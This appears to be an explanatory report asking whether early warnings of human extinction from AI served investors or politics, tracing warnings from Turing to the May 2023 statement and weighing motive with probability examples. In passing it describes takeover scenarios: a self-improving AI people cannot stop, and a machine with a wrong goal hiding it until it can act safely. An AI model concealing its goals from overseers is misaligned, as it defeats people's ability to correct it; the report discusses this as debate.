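# Were early warnings of human extinction from AI made for investors or for politics?

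## What exactly is claimed, and about whose warnings?

Extinction warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) are public statements that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all humans. Writers and mathematicians imagined machines taking control long before anyone could build such machines. Since about 2000, a small circle of researchers, writers and donors has worked mainly on this danger. The heads of AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, later began giving warnings too. These labs include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Critics make what this report calls the motive charge, that the warnings serve the people who give them by bringing in money, shaping regulation or gaining political advantage.

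Most of the warnings are about systems far more capable than a chatbot. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every field. The usual argument is that the first could lead to the second. An AGI could do AI research, so it could help build a better version of itself, which could build a better one again, until people faced a system they could not understand or stop. The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, writers, donors and organisations working to prevent such a catastrophe. A large share of their money comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and time.

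The charge returned to the news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team there, backed the warning and put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%. Anthropic was then preparing a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing.

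Why someone gives a warning is a separate question from whether it is true. A locksmith who warns of burglars profits from the warning, but it may still be true. Someone can also give up a career for a false belief. Evidence about motive matters mainly to listeners who cannot check the argument themselves and must decide how far to trust the speaker.

### Four versions of the charge

Critics seldom specify which accusation they are making. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a newsletter article from late 2024, describes the common version, in which executives cynically stir up fear of extinction to make their products look powerful or to put off regulation to some unspecified later date. Critics on the left popularized the idea, and the Republican politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance then took up variants of it. The suspicion already existed in January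 2015, when Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, gave $10 million to AI safety research. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) notes in a footnote that some observers immediately saw the gift as an attempt to head off public hostility to AI before it could hurt profits.

At least four accusations go under the one name, and evidence that would settle one of them can be irrelevant to another.

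The harshest version of the claim, the adoption version, is that people took up the belief itself because it benefited them. Marx (2026) comes close to this in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, arguing that predictions of disaster attract press coverage and impress potential investors. To prove adoption, a critic needs private statements that contradict the public ones, or evidence that people came to the belief after money was on offer. Early warnings, made when there was nothing to gain, count heavily against it. So do private expressions of the same concern. An employee of one AI lab told Obsolete that in very private talks with nearly everyone relevant, the concern had usually been genuine. The employee is an anonymous colleague and so a friendly witness, but this is at least testimony about what people say in private.

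A milder accusation, the timing version, is that people sincerely fear extinction but choose when, where and how loudly to say so based partly on what they stand to gain. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the writer Richard Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. He asks why a senior employee would make such a statement with the company's apparent approval, and answers with "criti-hype", a term that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that both relies on hype and adds to it. Proof that the speakers are sincere would not rebut this accusation. More useful evidence would be whether warnings cluster before funding rounds and votes, and whether they stop when silence is more advantageous. The timing can also count against the critics' claim. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both sounded more optimistic in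 public by late 2024, as their companies grew, than they had in earlier years.

It is also possible that nobody lied or timed their warnings. Rich donors may have paid for institutes, salaries and conferences for people who already feared AI, while people with other views went without. This selection effect would change which opinions the public hears without changing anyone's mind. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, makes a loud version of this accusation when he speaks of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" (reported in Basu 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). Testing it requires grant records and some estimate of how prominent the same people would have been without the grants, and letters and diaries are of little help.

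The last version of the claim is that motives were mixed. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be both alarm and advertisement, and that the alarm of Coxon and Amodei is part of the sale "intentional or not". This is plausible as a description of how the warnings affect an audience, but if intention doesn't matter, nothing a speaker thought or gave up could count against it as a claim about motive. To make it testable, we would have to specify how much the gain mattered, by asking whether the person would have given the same warning, as strongly, if it had brought in nothing.

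### Money or politics

Each version also needs to specify what the people giving the warnings stood to gain. In the investor version, it is capital. The reasoning is that investors pay for powerful technology, and a technology able to kill everyone must be extraordinarily powerful. Serazio's example is that an AI that could wipe out civilization can surely handle your work emails.

For *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) asked people in finance whether fear of AI attracts money, in the week of Hubinger's post. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said that the end of civilization does not come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the talk helped, because a grave threat makes spending on AI a necessity for companies and governments rather than a choice. He added that companies want this kind of attention before a share sale. The investor Paul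 Kedrosky reported a worry that the talk might instead provoke the White House into taking a stake in the company and diluting everyone else's. Such talk could plausibly affect investment, but even people in finance disagree about whether it helps or hurts. They were also all describing the market of 2026, so a share sale that year cannot explain earlier warnings such as a book from 2014.

The political version includes conflicting accusations. Some critics say the labs warn of a distant catastrophe to delay regulation. Others, including Yann LeCun, formerly Facebook's best-known AI researcher, say the labs want regulation because they expect to write it and smaller rivals would struggle to comply. Economists call that outcome regulatory capture. A third accusation is partisan. In September 2026, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the new wave of alarm was a coordinated "psyop"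 (psychological operation). They connected it to the election season and to growing competition from open-source AI, meaning models anyone may download and run.

President Trump went further and called the danger itself a hoax, which implies that the warnings are both false and dishonest. He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Trump meant to mock their business sense, but his question is also awkward for the view that the warnings are commercially useful.

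### The warnings up to May 2023

The message of September 2026 was old, but, as Garfinkle (2026) observed in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, people were now frightened enough to believe it. Asking where it came from requires a cut-off for "early", and May 2023 is a sensible one. That month, AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. After that, the warning was an established part of politics and the AI business, and almost anyone who repeated it had an audience whose support was worth having.

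The financial stakes varied enormously even within the early period. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and over the next two years the market value of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training large AI models, rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion. There is therefore more reason to suspect a financial motive behind a warning from the spring of 2023 than behind one from 2005. The table lists the main dates. Those between 1993 and January 2015, except for Good's 1998 note, come from a chronology by Pueyo.

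| Date | Who | What they said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Alan Turing, mathematician | Told BBC listeners that thinking machines might surpass people |
| 1960 | Norbert Wiener, mathematician | Warned in *Science* that people might lose control of learning machines |
| 1965 | I. J. Good, statistician | Described an "intelligence explosion", on the whole with hope |
| 1993 | Vernor Vinge, mathematician and novelist | Gave a deeply pessimistic talk on superhuman intelligence to a NASA audience |
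| 1998 | I. J. Good | Wrote that such a machine probably meant extinction |
| 2000 | Singularity Institute, California | Began work on "friendly" AI, with Eliezer Yudkowsky as its researcher |
| 2005 | Nick Bostrom, philosopher | Founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford |
| 2012 | Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype, with Martin Rees and Huw Price | Founded a centre at Cambridge for the study of existential risk |
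| April 2014 | Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two other physicists and AI scholars | Wrote that dismissing superintelligence could be "our worst mistake ever" |
| July 2014 | Nick Bostrom | Published the book *Superintelligence* |
| October 2014 | Elon Musk | Called AI probably the biggest existential threat |
| February 2015 | Sam Altman | Called it probably the greatest threat to humanity's "continued existence", months before OpenAI's founding |
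| March 2023 | Musk and thousands of others | Signed an open letter asking the labs to pause |
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, AI scientist | Left Google to speak about the risks |
| May 2023 | AI scientists and company heads | Signed the one-sentence statement on extinction |

Turing, Wiener and Good matter most to the question of motive, because they wrote before there was an AI safety movement to please or an AI lab to invest in. Their warnings are also easy to overstate. Turing gave two talks in or about 1951. In one he called the danger that machines would surpass us "remote but not astronomically remote". In the other he said that at some stage we should expect the machines to take control, and referred his listeners to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's Victorian satire. Scholars still disagree about how much of this was a joke, perhaps at the expense of intellectuals who feared for their jobs.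 Turing spoke of humiliation and loss of control, but he did not say that everyone would die.

Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that a machine can outgrow its designer's understanding, since a program that learned to play checkers could beat the person who wrote it after 10 to 20 hours of play. Machines also work faster than people, who may therefore grasp what a machine is doing only when it is too late to intervene. And a machine pursues the purpose it was given, even if that isn't what people had in mind. In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory set to maximum output bankrupts its owner by making bottles that don't sell. His other example was nuclear war, where nobody could train a machine on real wars because enough of them to learn from would probably leave "humanity already wiped out". Commanders would have to use war games instead,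 and if the scoring differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points in a war the country did not survive. Much of the modern case is already in his paper. Bostrom and later writers added, according to Jacobin's summary, that a machine with the wrong goal would have reason to hide this until it could safely act.

Good, who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, held research posts in Oxford and at the Atlas Computer Laboratory in 1965, when he set out the reasoning that almost every later warning relies on. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all intellectual activities would design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. But his paper opened with the claim that human survival depended on building such a machine early. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing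 we ever invent*, points out that quotations usually drop this opening, along with Good's proviso that the machine be "docile enough" to tell us how to control it. Gray (2023), in *The human era is ending*, quotes a 1998 autobiographical note in which Good, writing in the third person, called humans "lemmings" and said he now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would stop anyone from holding the machines back.

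On a strict definition, only the 1998 note is an extinction warning. Good, the statistician who wrote it, was past retirement age and had nothing to sell. He did have some contact with industry, since IBM had asked him in 1960 to assess an early neural network (a program loosely modelled on brain cells), but his published paper was the optimistic one. These three show that the fear can arise without investors, so the AI industry did not invent it, but they don't explain why a company founder repeated it half a century later.

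### Four groups of warners

The people who warned between 2000 and 2023 stood to gain different things, and it helps to sort them by what they lived on.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom were independent writers and philosophers in the sense that neither had an AI product to sell, but they depended on institutes funded by gifts and grants. Bostrom's book became a bestseller, and a large European research grant followed in 2015. The selection effect is the accusation to take seriously in their case, because an institute for the study of catastrophe is unlikely to last if it finds none to study.

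Company founders had far more at stake. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis started DeepMind, which Google later bought. Altman helped found OpenAI, and Amodei worked at Google and OpenAI before founding Anthropic. They needed capital, staff who were hard to find, and governments that would tolerate their work. A warning could also justify the company's existence, on the reasoning that careless people would build AI if careful people did not. All four versions of the charge could plausibly apply to the founders, whether the alleged motive is attracting investors or political influence.

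Musk and Tallinn, by contrast, paid to spread warnings. A wealthy backer who does this does not appear to be doing it for money, so a critic has to point to something else, such as influence, reputation or a stake in the industry. Musk had all three at one time or another. He was an early funder of OpenAI and later started his own AI company, so the date of each of his statements matters as much as its content.

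Hawking, Russell, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were scientists who had made their reputations through other work. Hawking was a physicist, and Russell was a professor of computer science at Berkeley. Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, had not joined a big technology company, while Hinton worked for Google until May 2023. Scientists can also want attention and research money, but these four could get both without warning about extinction.

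A finding about one group does not necessarily apply to another. If an email showed that a founder had talked up extinction to recruit engineers, it would not be evidence against Russell, nor is Russell's independence evidence that the founder was sincere. But the groups were connected. Musk's $10 million paid for a worldwide research programme through the Future of Life Institute, whose founders and advisers included both scientists and company heads. Some academics who look independent by job title may therefore have shared a donor with people who do not, and they can be identified only from the grant records.

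## How were the early warnings received?

In the 2000s, hardly anyone outside a small circle argued with extinction warnings, because most AI researchers regarded AGI itself as a fantasy. Legg, the DeepMind co-founder, decided more than 20 years ago that human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2028. He recalled in a 2023 TIME profile that both Hinton and Bengio had thought this "pretty crazy". At DeepMind, he raised AGI and its risks with job applicants to see how they reacted, because many people found the subject "completely bonkers". Hassabis seems to have felt pressure from this skepticism too. In *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson describes him hesitating mid-sentence on a conference stage in August 2010 before he said "AGI".

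The scorn from other AI researchers counts somewhat against the charge that people adopted the fear because they stood to gain from it. Anyone who wanted those researchers' respect would have chosen a different subject. But a researcher scorned by colleagues could still get money from a few rich believers, and people mocked Legg's forecast more than his worry about what would follow.

### The replies of 2014 to 2018

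In May 2014, the Independent article *Stephen Hawking* brought the warning to a mass readership. The article, which had first appeared a month earlier, began from *Transcendence*, a film about a superintelligent machine, and argued that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) ended by complaining that almost nobody did serious research on the problem outside four named non-profit institutes. Three of the four authors sat on the advisory board of one of these, as the University of Cambridge (2014) mentioned when it announced the piece. A suspicious reader could have taken the ending for an appeal for funds, but the best-known replies of the next few years ignored that possibility and attacked the prediction.

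Musk drew most of the criticism. In August 2014 he tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and in October he said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". The Future of Life Institute's open letter on beneficial AI, published in January 2015, was much milder and did not mention extinction. According to the encyclopedia article *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence*, the letter called it "timely" to research more than just how to make AI more capable, citing AI's possible benefits and drawbacks.

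Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, tried to change Musk's mind in private. Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, reported that Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner at his home on 19 November 2014, along with two Facebook executives and two of the company's AI researchers. LeCun, one of the researchers, recalled Musk telling the table, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." This is decent evidence that Musk was sincere, because the remark was private and LeCun disagreed with it. A few weeks later, though, Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars, so he evidently still wanted better AI in his own products even though he feared superintelligence.

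Zuckerberg's best-known public reply came in an interview with the German newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* (Baltic Media, *Mark Zuckerberg*, 2016). People remember it for the word "hysterical", which Fox Business' *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks Elon Musk is Wrong on AI* printed as a direct quotation. Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg* only paraphrased him as finding Musk's reaction a little on the hysterical side. He argued that machines serve people by default and will continue to "unless we really mess something up". In July 2017 he went further and called Musk's views "pretty irresponsible", arguing that panic could delay self-driving cars and medical AI. Musk answered that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited".

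Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots today to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and critics have repeated the comparison ever since. This short version comes from a March 2016 conference covered in Higginbotham's *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016). Ng had used the image a year earlier in an interview with the news site Fusion, which Robohub reposted on 27 February 2015 as *The case against killer robots*. The full version, preserved on Splinter under the same title, is more careful. Ng said that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said both might be urgent in hundreds of years, but nobody could do anything productive about either now.

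Ng argued that human-level AI was far off. Translation programs had by then been trained on more parallel English and Chinese text than a person could read in a lifetime, yet they translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human learning must work differently, and that human-level AI would need ideas nobody had yet. He worried more about jobs. By 2023, according to TIME, Hinton and Bengio expected human-level AI within five to 20 years. On that estimate, it is too close for the Mars comparison to hold, even if Ng was right about the programs of 2015.

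These critics thought the warnings were mistaken. Calling someone hysterical implies that their fear is sincere, and Ng's complaint was that the work was premature. Two scientists made similar criticisms when they attacked the writer Sam Harris at an Amazon conference in March 2018, according to a recording that Metz obtained. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, told Harris, "This is something you have made up", by which he seems to have meant that no evidence could prove or disprove it. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, called the worry a fringe argument that appealed to philosophers and writers rather than to people who built AI. Zuckerberg came nearest to an accusation of bad faith when he spoke of people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", but he added that he didn't understand why they did it. City A.M.'s *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk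 are embroiled in a geeky spat* recalled that Musk's warnings had won him a "Luddite of the year" award. Critics give that sort of prize to someone they think is holding technology back, not to someone they suspect of advertising it.

Few people accused the early warners of a commercial motive, probably because most of the famous ones had no AI to sell in 2014 and 2015, while their critics worked at Facebook and Baidu, which were investing heavily in it. Musk was the exception, and critics would have had some evidence for such a charge against him. At a private meeting of AI researchers in January 2017, he said that people could live alongside superintelligence only by connecting their brains directly to machines. A few months later he unveiled Neuralink, a company with $100 million in backing to build such connections. Some people did suspect the warners' motives, as the reaction to Musk's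 2015 gift showed, but this suspicion remained uncommon for several years.

### GPT-2 and the pause letter

A wider audience started to suspect that the warnings were marketing in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue any text it was given. OpenAI published only a small version, saying that people might use the full one to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Many AI researchers called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and the complete model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In the meantime, it had set up a for-profit arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft.

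The episode is a poor test of extinction warnings, because OpenAI said it feared misuse by people and did not mention extinction in its announcement. The harmless outcome also does not prove that the caution was fake, since a company that releases a model in stages to look for misuse will sometimes find none. But the episode gave critics a pattern they would apply again, in which a lab describes its own product as dangerous and the press writes about how powerful it must be.

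In its pause letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI labs to stop work for six months on anything more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. The institute asked whether people should build "nonhuman minds" that might one day "outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and also raised concerns about disinformation and lost jobs. Musk signed the letter. Fortune had carried a report on 28 February that he was working on a rival to OpenAI, and he announced the company, xAI, in July.

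New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* suggested that warnings kept two prominent believers, Musk and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, in the news and improved their image as "futurist gurus", but conceded that they "might actually believe it, too". A stronger commercial argument is that a newcomer with no model near the limit loses little from a pause, while the leader has to wait. Musk's interest was real, and he should have disclosed it prominently. But it cannot explain what he told Zuckerberg's guests more than eight years earlier, or why thousands of people without an AI company signed the same letter.

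### The statement of May 2023

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published the 22-word statement on extinction on 30 May 2023. It called for reducing the risk to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but did not say how to reduce it. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* counted over 350 signatories, among them Hinton, Altman and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Hassabis and executives from Anthropic and Stability AI also signed.

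Dan Hendrycks, who directed the centre, called the statement a "coming out" for people in the industry. He said many of them had been voicing such concerns in private while the public assumed there were only a handful of "doomers". If he was right, this is evidence against the adoption version, though Hendrycks had organised the statement and wanted it to look representative. He also compared the signatories to the atomic scientists who warned about their own invention.

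Hostile reactions came within a day or so, and many questioned the signatories' motives. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harm that AI does now, told Popular Science, "Don't be fooled: it's self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm." The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff called the statement "a form of bluffing", by people shouting "hold me back!" In an email to the magazine, however, he wrote of the signatories, "They mean well. Most of them."

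Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) collected more criticism. Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, dismissed the claim of extinction as "BS" and the statement as a bid for attention. Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch observed that executives happily joined forces over a hypothetical catastrophe but were much more reticent about harm that their products could be seen causing. She also pointed out that the statement, unlike the March letter, did not ask for a pause, which would have risked freezing OpenAI's lead. Critics had suspected Musk's motives because he demanded a pause, and they now suspected Altman's because he did not. Both suspicions fit the men's commercial positions, but since critics could find an interest behind either choice, finding one is weak evidence of motive.

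The writer Robert Bateman made a more specific criticism, comparing Altman's words with his conduct. A few weeks earlier, Altman had talked about leaving the European market over proposed rules that would have made companies disclose their training data. This damages his standing as a friend of regulation more than his claim to fear extinction, because someone could hold that fear and think disclosure rules irrelevant to it. Salon itself concluded that fear is "a powerful sales tool", relying on a column by Brian Merchant of the *Los Angeles Times*. But the fear in Merchant's column was a company's fear of being left behind by competitors who buy AI. That fear plainly sells software, but this isn't evidence about whether the fear of extinction does.

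By late June, a *Nature* editorial had repeated the charge. It told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and argued that the spectre of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Governments were more receptive. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) notes that the question of extinction reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament that year, before Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November.

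Price, a philosopher, had co-founded the Cambridge centre with Tallinn, so he was defending his own field, but his reply to *Nature* should be judged on its reasoning. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we may ignore it. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price takes this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology able to destroy the species. Anyone who dismisses the danger therefore has to be extraordinarily sure. The obvious objection is that this rule would let any crank stop anything by describing a large enough catastrophe. Price answers that the probabilities AI experts quote are far from tiny, and that we should rely on experts to sort serious warnings from silly ones. He advises decision-makers to disregard attacks on a warner's motives unless they bear on the credibility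 of the advice. But when nobody has yet observed a danger, an expert's warning rests mostly on the expert's credibility, so Price's exception makes motives relevant again.

Not all critics doubted the signatories' sincerity. In *AI Risks*, published on Schneier on Security in October 2023, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders wrote that the people who warned of doom "mean the words they use". They suspected greed mainly among those who talked about national security and competition with China. They objected to the extinction warning because it could draw attention away from racist policing software, badly paid data workers and other existing harms.

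### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Baker and *Nature* both combined the argument that the warnings were a distraction with a charge about the motive behind them. These are separate claims, because a warning's sincerity doesn't determine whether it crowds out other problems. *Nature* linked them by invoking a magician's "sleight of hand", which implies that the distraction is intentional.

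The worry is older than the statement. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo argued in 2016 that misguided fears about AI could divert resources. By 2022, experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that stories about superintelligence, while important, might distract the public from more pressing issues. One of them, a humanities scholar, said that the thought experiments in Bostrom's and Tegmark's books make the subject very easy to talk about, but that this does not mean the greatest risk lies there.

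*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

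Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows the difference the catastrophic headlines made to these ratings. The adjusted p-value is roughly the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if this value is below 0.05.

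| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
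| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, and mostly did not make them less worried about other things. If anything, participants in the first experiment also rated AI as more capable of immediate harm. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing, and more likely to cause, immediate harm than existential harm.

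In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which suggests a distraction effect, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment did not reproduce it, and deserves more weight because it was larger and had each participant rate every statement rather than one per category. A large distraction effect on attitudes now looks unlikely, but a small one is still possible, because failing to detect an effect does not show that there is none.

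The paper's title is therefore slightly stronger than its text, which reports no "consistent evidence" of distraction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary sympathetic to the extinction warnings, went further and took the study to prove that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" draw attention away from present ones.

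The experiments measured what people thought after reading five headlines in one sitting, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. They also took place a year after the May statement. If the coverage of 2023 had already shifted people's priorities, it would have shifted them in the control group too, so comparing the groups could not reveal that change.

There is some evidence that the warnings don't move the public much in any direction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and don't see a connection to their own lives. Drawing on public opinion and a message test with 1,063 people, they found that jobs, relationships and mental health were more promising subjects. They work for advocacy groups that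 want the public to act, so they had reason to look hard for messages that work. If they are right, extinction is a poor slogan for anyone seeking mass political support, although it might still impress an investor or a minister.

The argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms is also most likely to be true of ministers and legislators. A survey participant can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee that spends a morning on superintelligence has one less morning for software used in policing, and a foundation can't spend the same money on both. Surveys of attitudes don't measure how time or money is divided. Testing the argument would require counting hearings, bills, staff and grants before and after May 2023, then estimating how much of the new attention would otherwise have gone to present harms and how much would never have gone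 to AI at all. The attention given to the Bletchley Park summit, for example, could be of either kind.

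## How can one tell whether a warning was made for gain?

Some critics of the May 2023 statement inferred from the signatories' commercial interests alone that the danger was invented. Philosophers call this the genetic fallacy, judging a claim by where it came from instead of by what supports it. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study showed that voters would otherwise reject her. The position may still be right. Klement adds that if the same position had cost her campaign donations, we might admire her courage, but that wouldn't make her right either.

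The fallacy can also lead people to reject good news. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* mentions factory owners whose studies show that their pollution is within the legal limits. People may dismiss these studies as self-serving even if the studies are sound.

Klement's explanation depends on the difference between an unreliable source and one that is reliably wrong. A magic eight ball, the toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time. Learning that someone got a belief from one removes a reason to share the belief but doesn't give us a reason to think it false. A bad motive would be evidence against a warning only if it made people warn more often when there is no danger than when there is. Klement thinks reliably wrong sources are rare, and suggests as an example teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents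 believe.

*Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a web page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this reasoning to AI. It argues that knowing whether executives can raise money by talking about danger helps readers a little in deciding how far to trust them, but not much in judging the danger, so readers should examine the arguments instead. Yudkowsky and Soares have an interest in this answer, since their own warning is also under suspicion, but the logic is right. Still, people who cannot judge the arguments need to know whether the experts would have said the same thing if the facts were different.

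### How much is a biased warning worth?

*A defense of Columbo* (2010), a paper on probability in criminal investigations, separates evidence from a witness's report of it, because a witness may report something that did not happen, by mistake or on purpose. The listener therefore has to ask how probable the report would be if the claim were true, and how probable it would be if the claim were false. The report is informative only if these two probabilities differ.

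Suppose, for illustration, that a listener starts from a 10% chance that the danger is real, and that a sincere expert would warn with probability 0.6 if it is real and 0.2 if it is not. Out of 1,000 such cases, the danger is real in 100, and the expert warns in 60 of those. The expert also warns in 180 of the 900 safe cases. The danger is therefore real in 60 of the 240 cases with a warning, so hearing one raises the chance of danger from 10% to 25%.

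Now suppose the speaker profits from alarm and would warn with probability 0.9 whether or not the danger is real. This speaker warns in 90 of the 100 dangerous worlds and 810 of the 900 safe ones. Of the 900 warnings in total, 90 come from dangerous worlds, so the listener's estimate of the danger stays at 10%.

Usually the listener doesn't know which kind of speaker is talking. If both kinds seem equally likely, the listener can expect a warning in 75 of the dangerous worlds and 495 of the safe ones, so the chance of danger given a warning is 75 out of 570, or about 13%. A warning that may have been made for gain is therefore still weak evidence for the danger.

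A warning should also make the listener more suspicious of the speaker. Profit-seekers warn much more readily and account for 450 of the 570 expected warnings, so hearing a warning raises the chance that the speaker is a profit-seeker from 50% to 79%. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) describes a model in which a listener infers both the truth and the speaker's bias from the same words. Listeners would be wrong, though, to let this suspicion push their estimate of the danger below the 10% they started with.

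The paper takes its title from the one situation in which a biased message can lower belief. If a speaker has every reason to present the best available evidence but offers only weak evidence, the listener may reasonably conclude that nothing better exists. But the listener should lower their estimate because the evidence is weak, and they have to look at the argument to notice that.

The same calculation applies to reassurance. In the table, anyone who does not warn says there is nothing to worry about, and a speaker who profits from reassurance gives it with probability 0.9 whatever the facts. The starting point is again 10%.

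| What the listener thinks of the speaker | Chance of danger after a warning | After a reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly sincere | 25% | 5% |
| Equally likely to be sincere or to profit from warnings | 13% | 6% |
| Equally likely to be sincere or to profit from reassurance | 21% | 8% |
| Certainly speaking for profit | 10% | 10% |

A warning from someone who may have had a reason to reassure us is almost as credible as one from a speaker we know to be sincere. So a critic who finds that a speaker has money at stake still has to show whether the speaker stood to gain by warning people or by reassuring them.

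In the table, evidence about motive can raise the estimate only to 25%, even if it proves that the speaker is sincere, because sincere experts can be wrong. A sincere fanatic who would warn with probability 0.9 whatever the facts is as uninformative as a paid speaker. To raise the estimate further, the listener needs evidence about AI or a second expert who reached the same view independently. With these numbers, a second sincere and independent warning would raise the estimate to 50%.

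### How far does money bend research?

This example makes the extreme assumption that the profit-seeker ignores the facts completely. Medicine provides a more realistic example, because drug companies pay for many studies of their own products, and researchers can compare these with studies that have other funding. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) covers 75 papers that made such comparisons. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as the others to find that the sponsor's product worked well (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the other studies found this, for instance, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second.

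The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. But their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. In the University of Sydney's announcement, *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017), Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, said the review provided "definitive evidence" of bias. The announcement said a sponsor can influence a study's outcome through how its questions are framed and how it is designed, among other ways.

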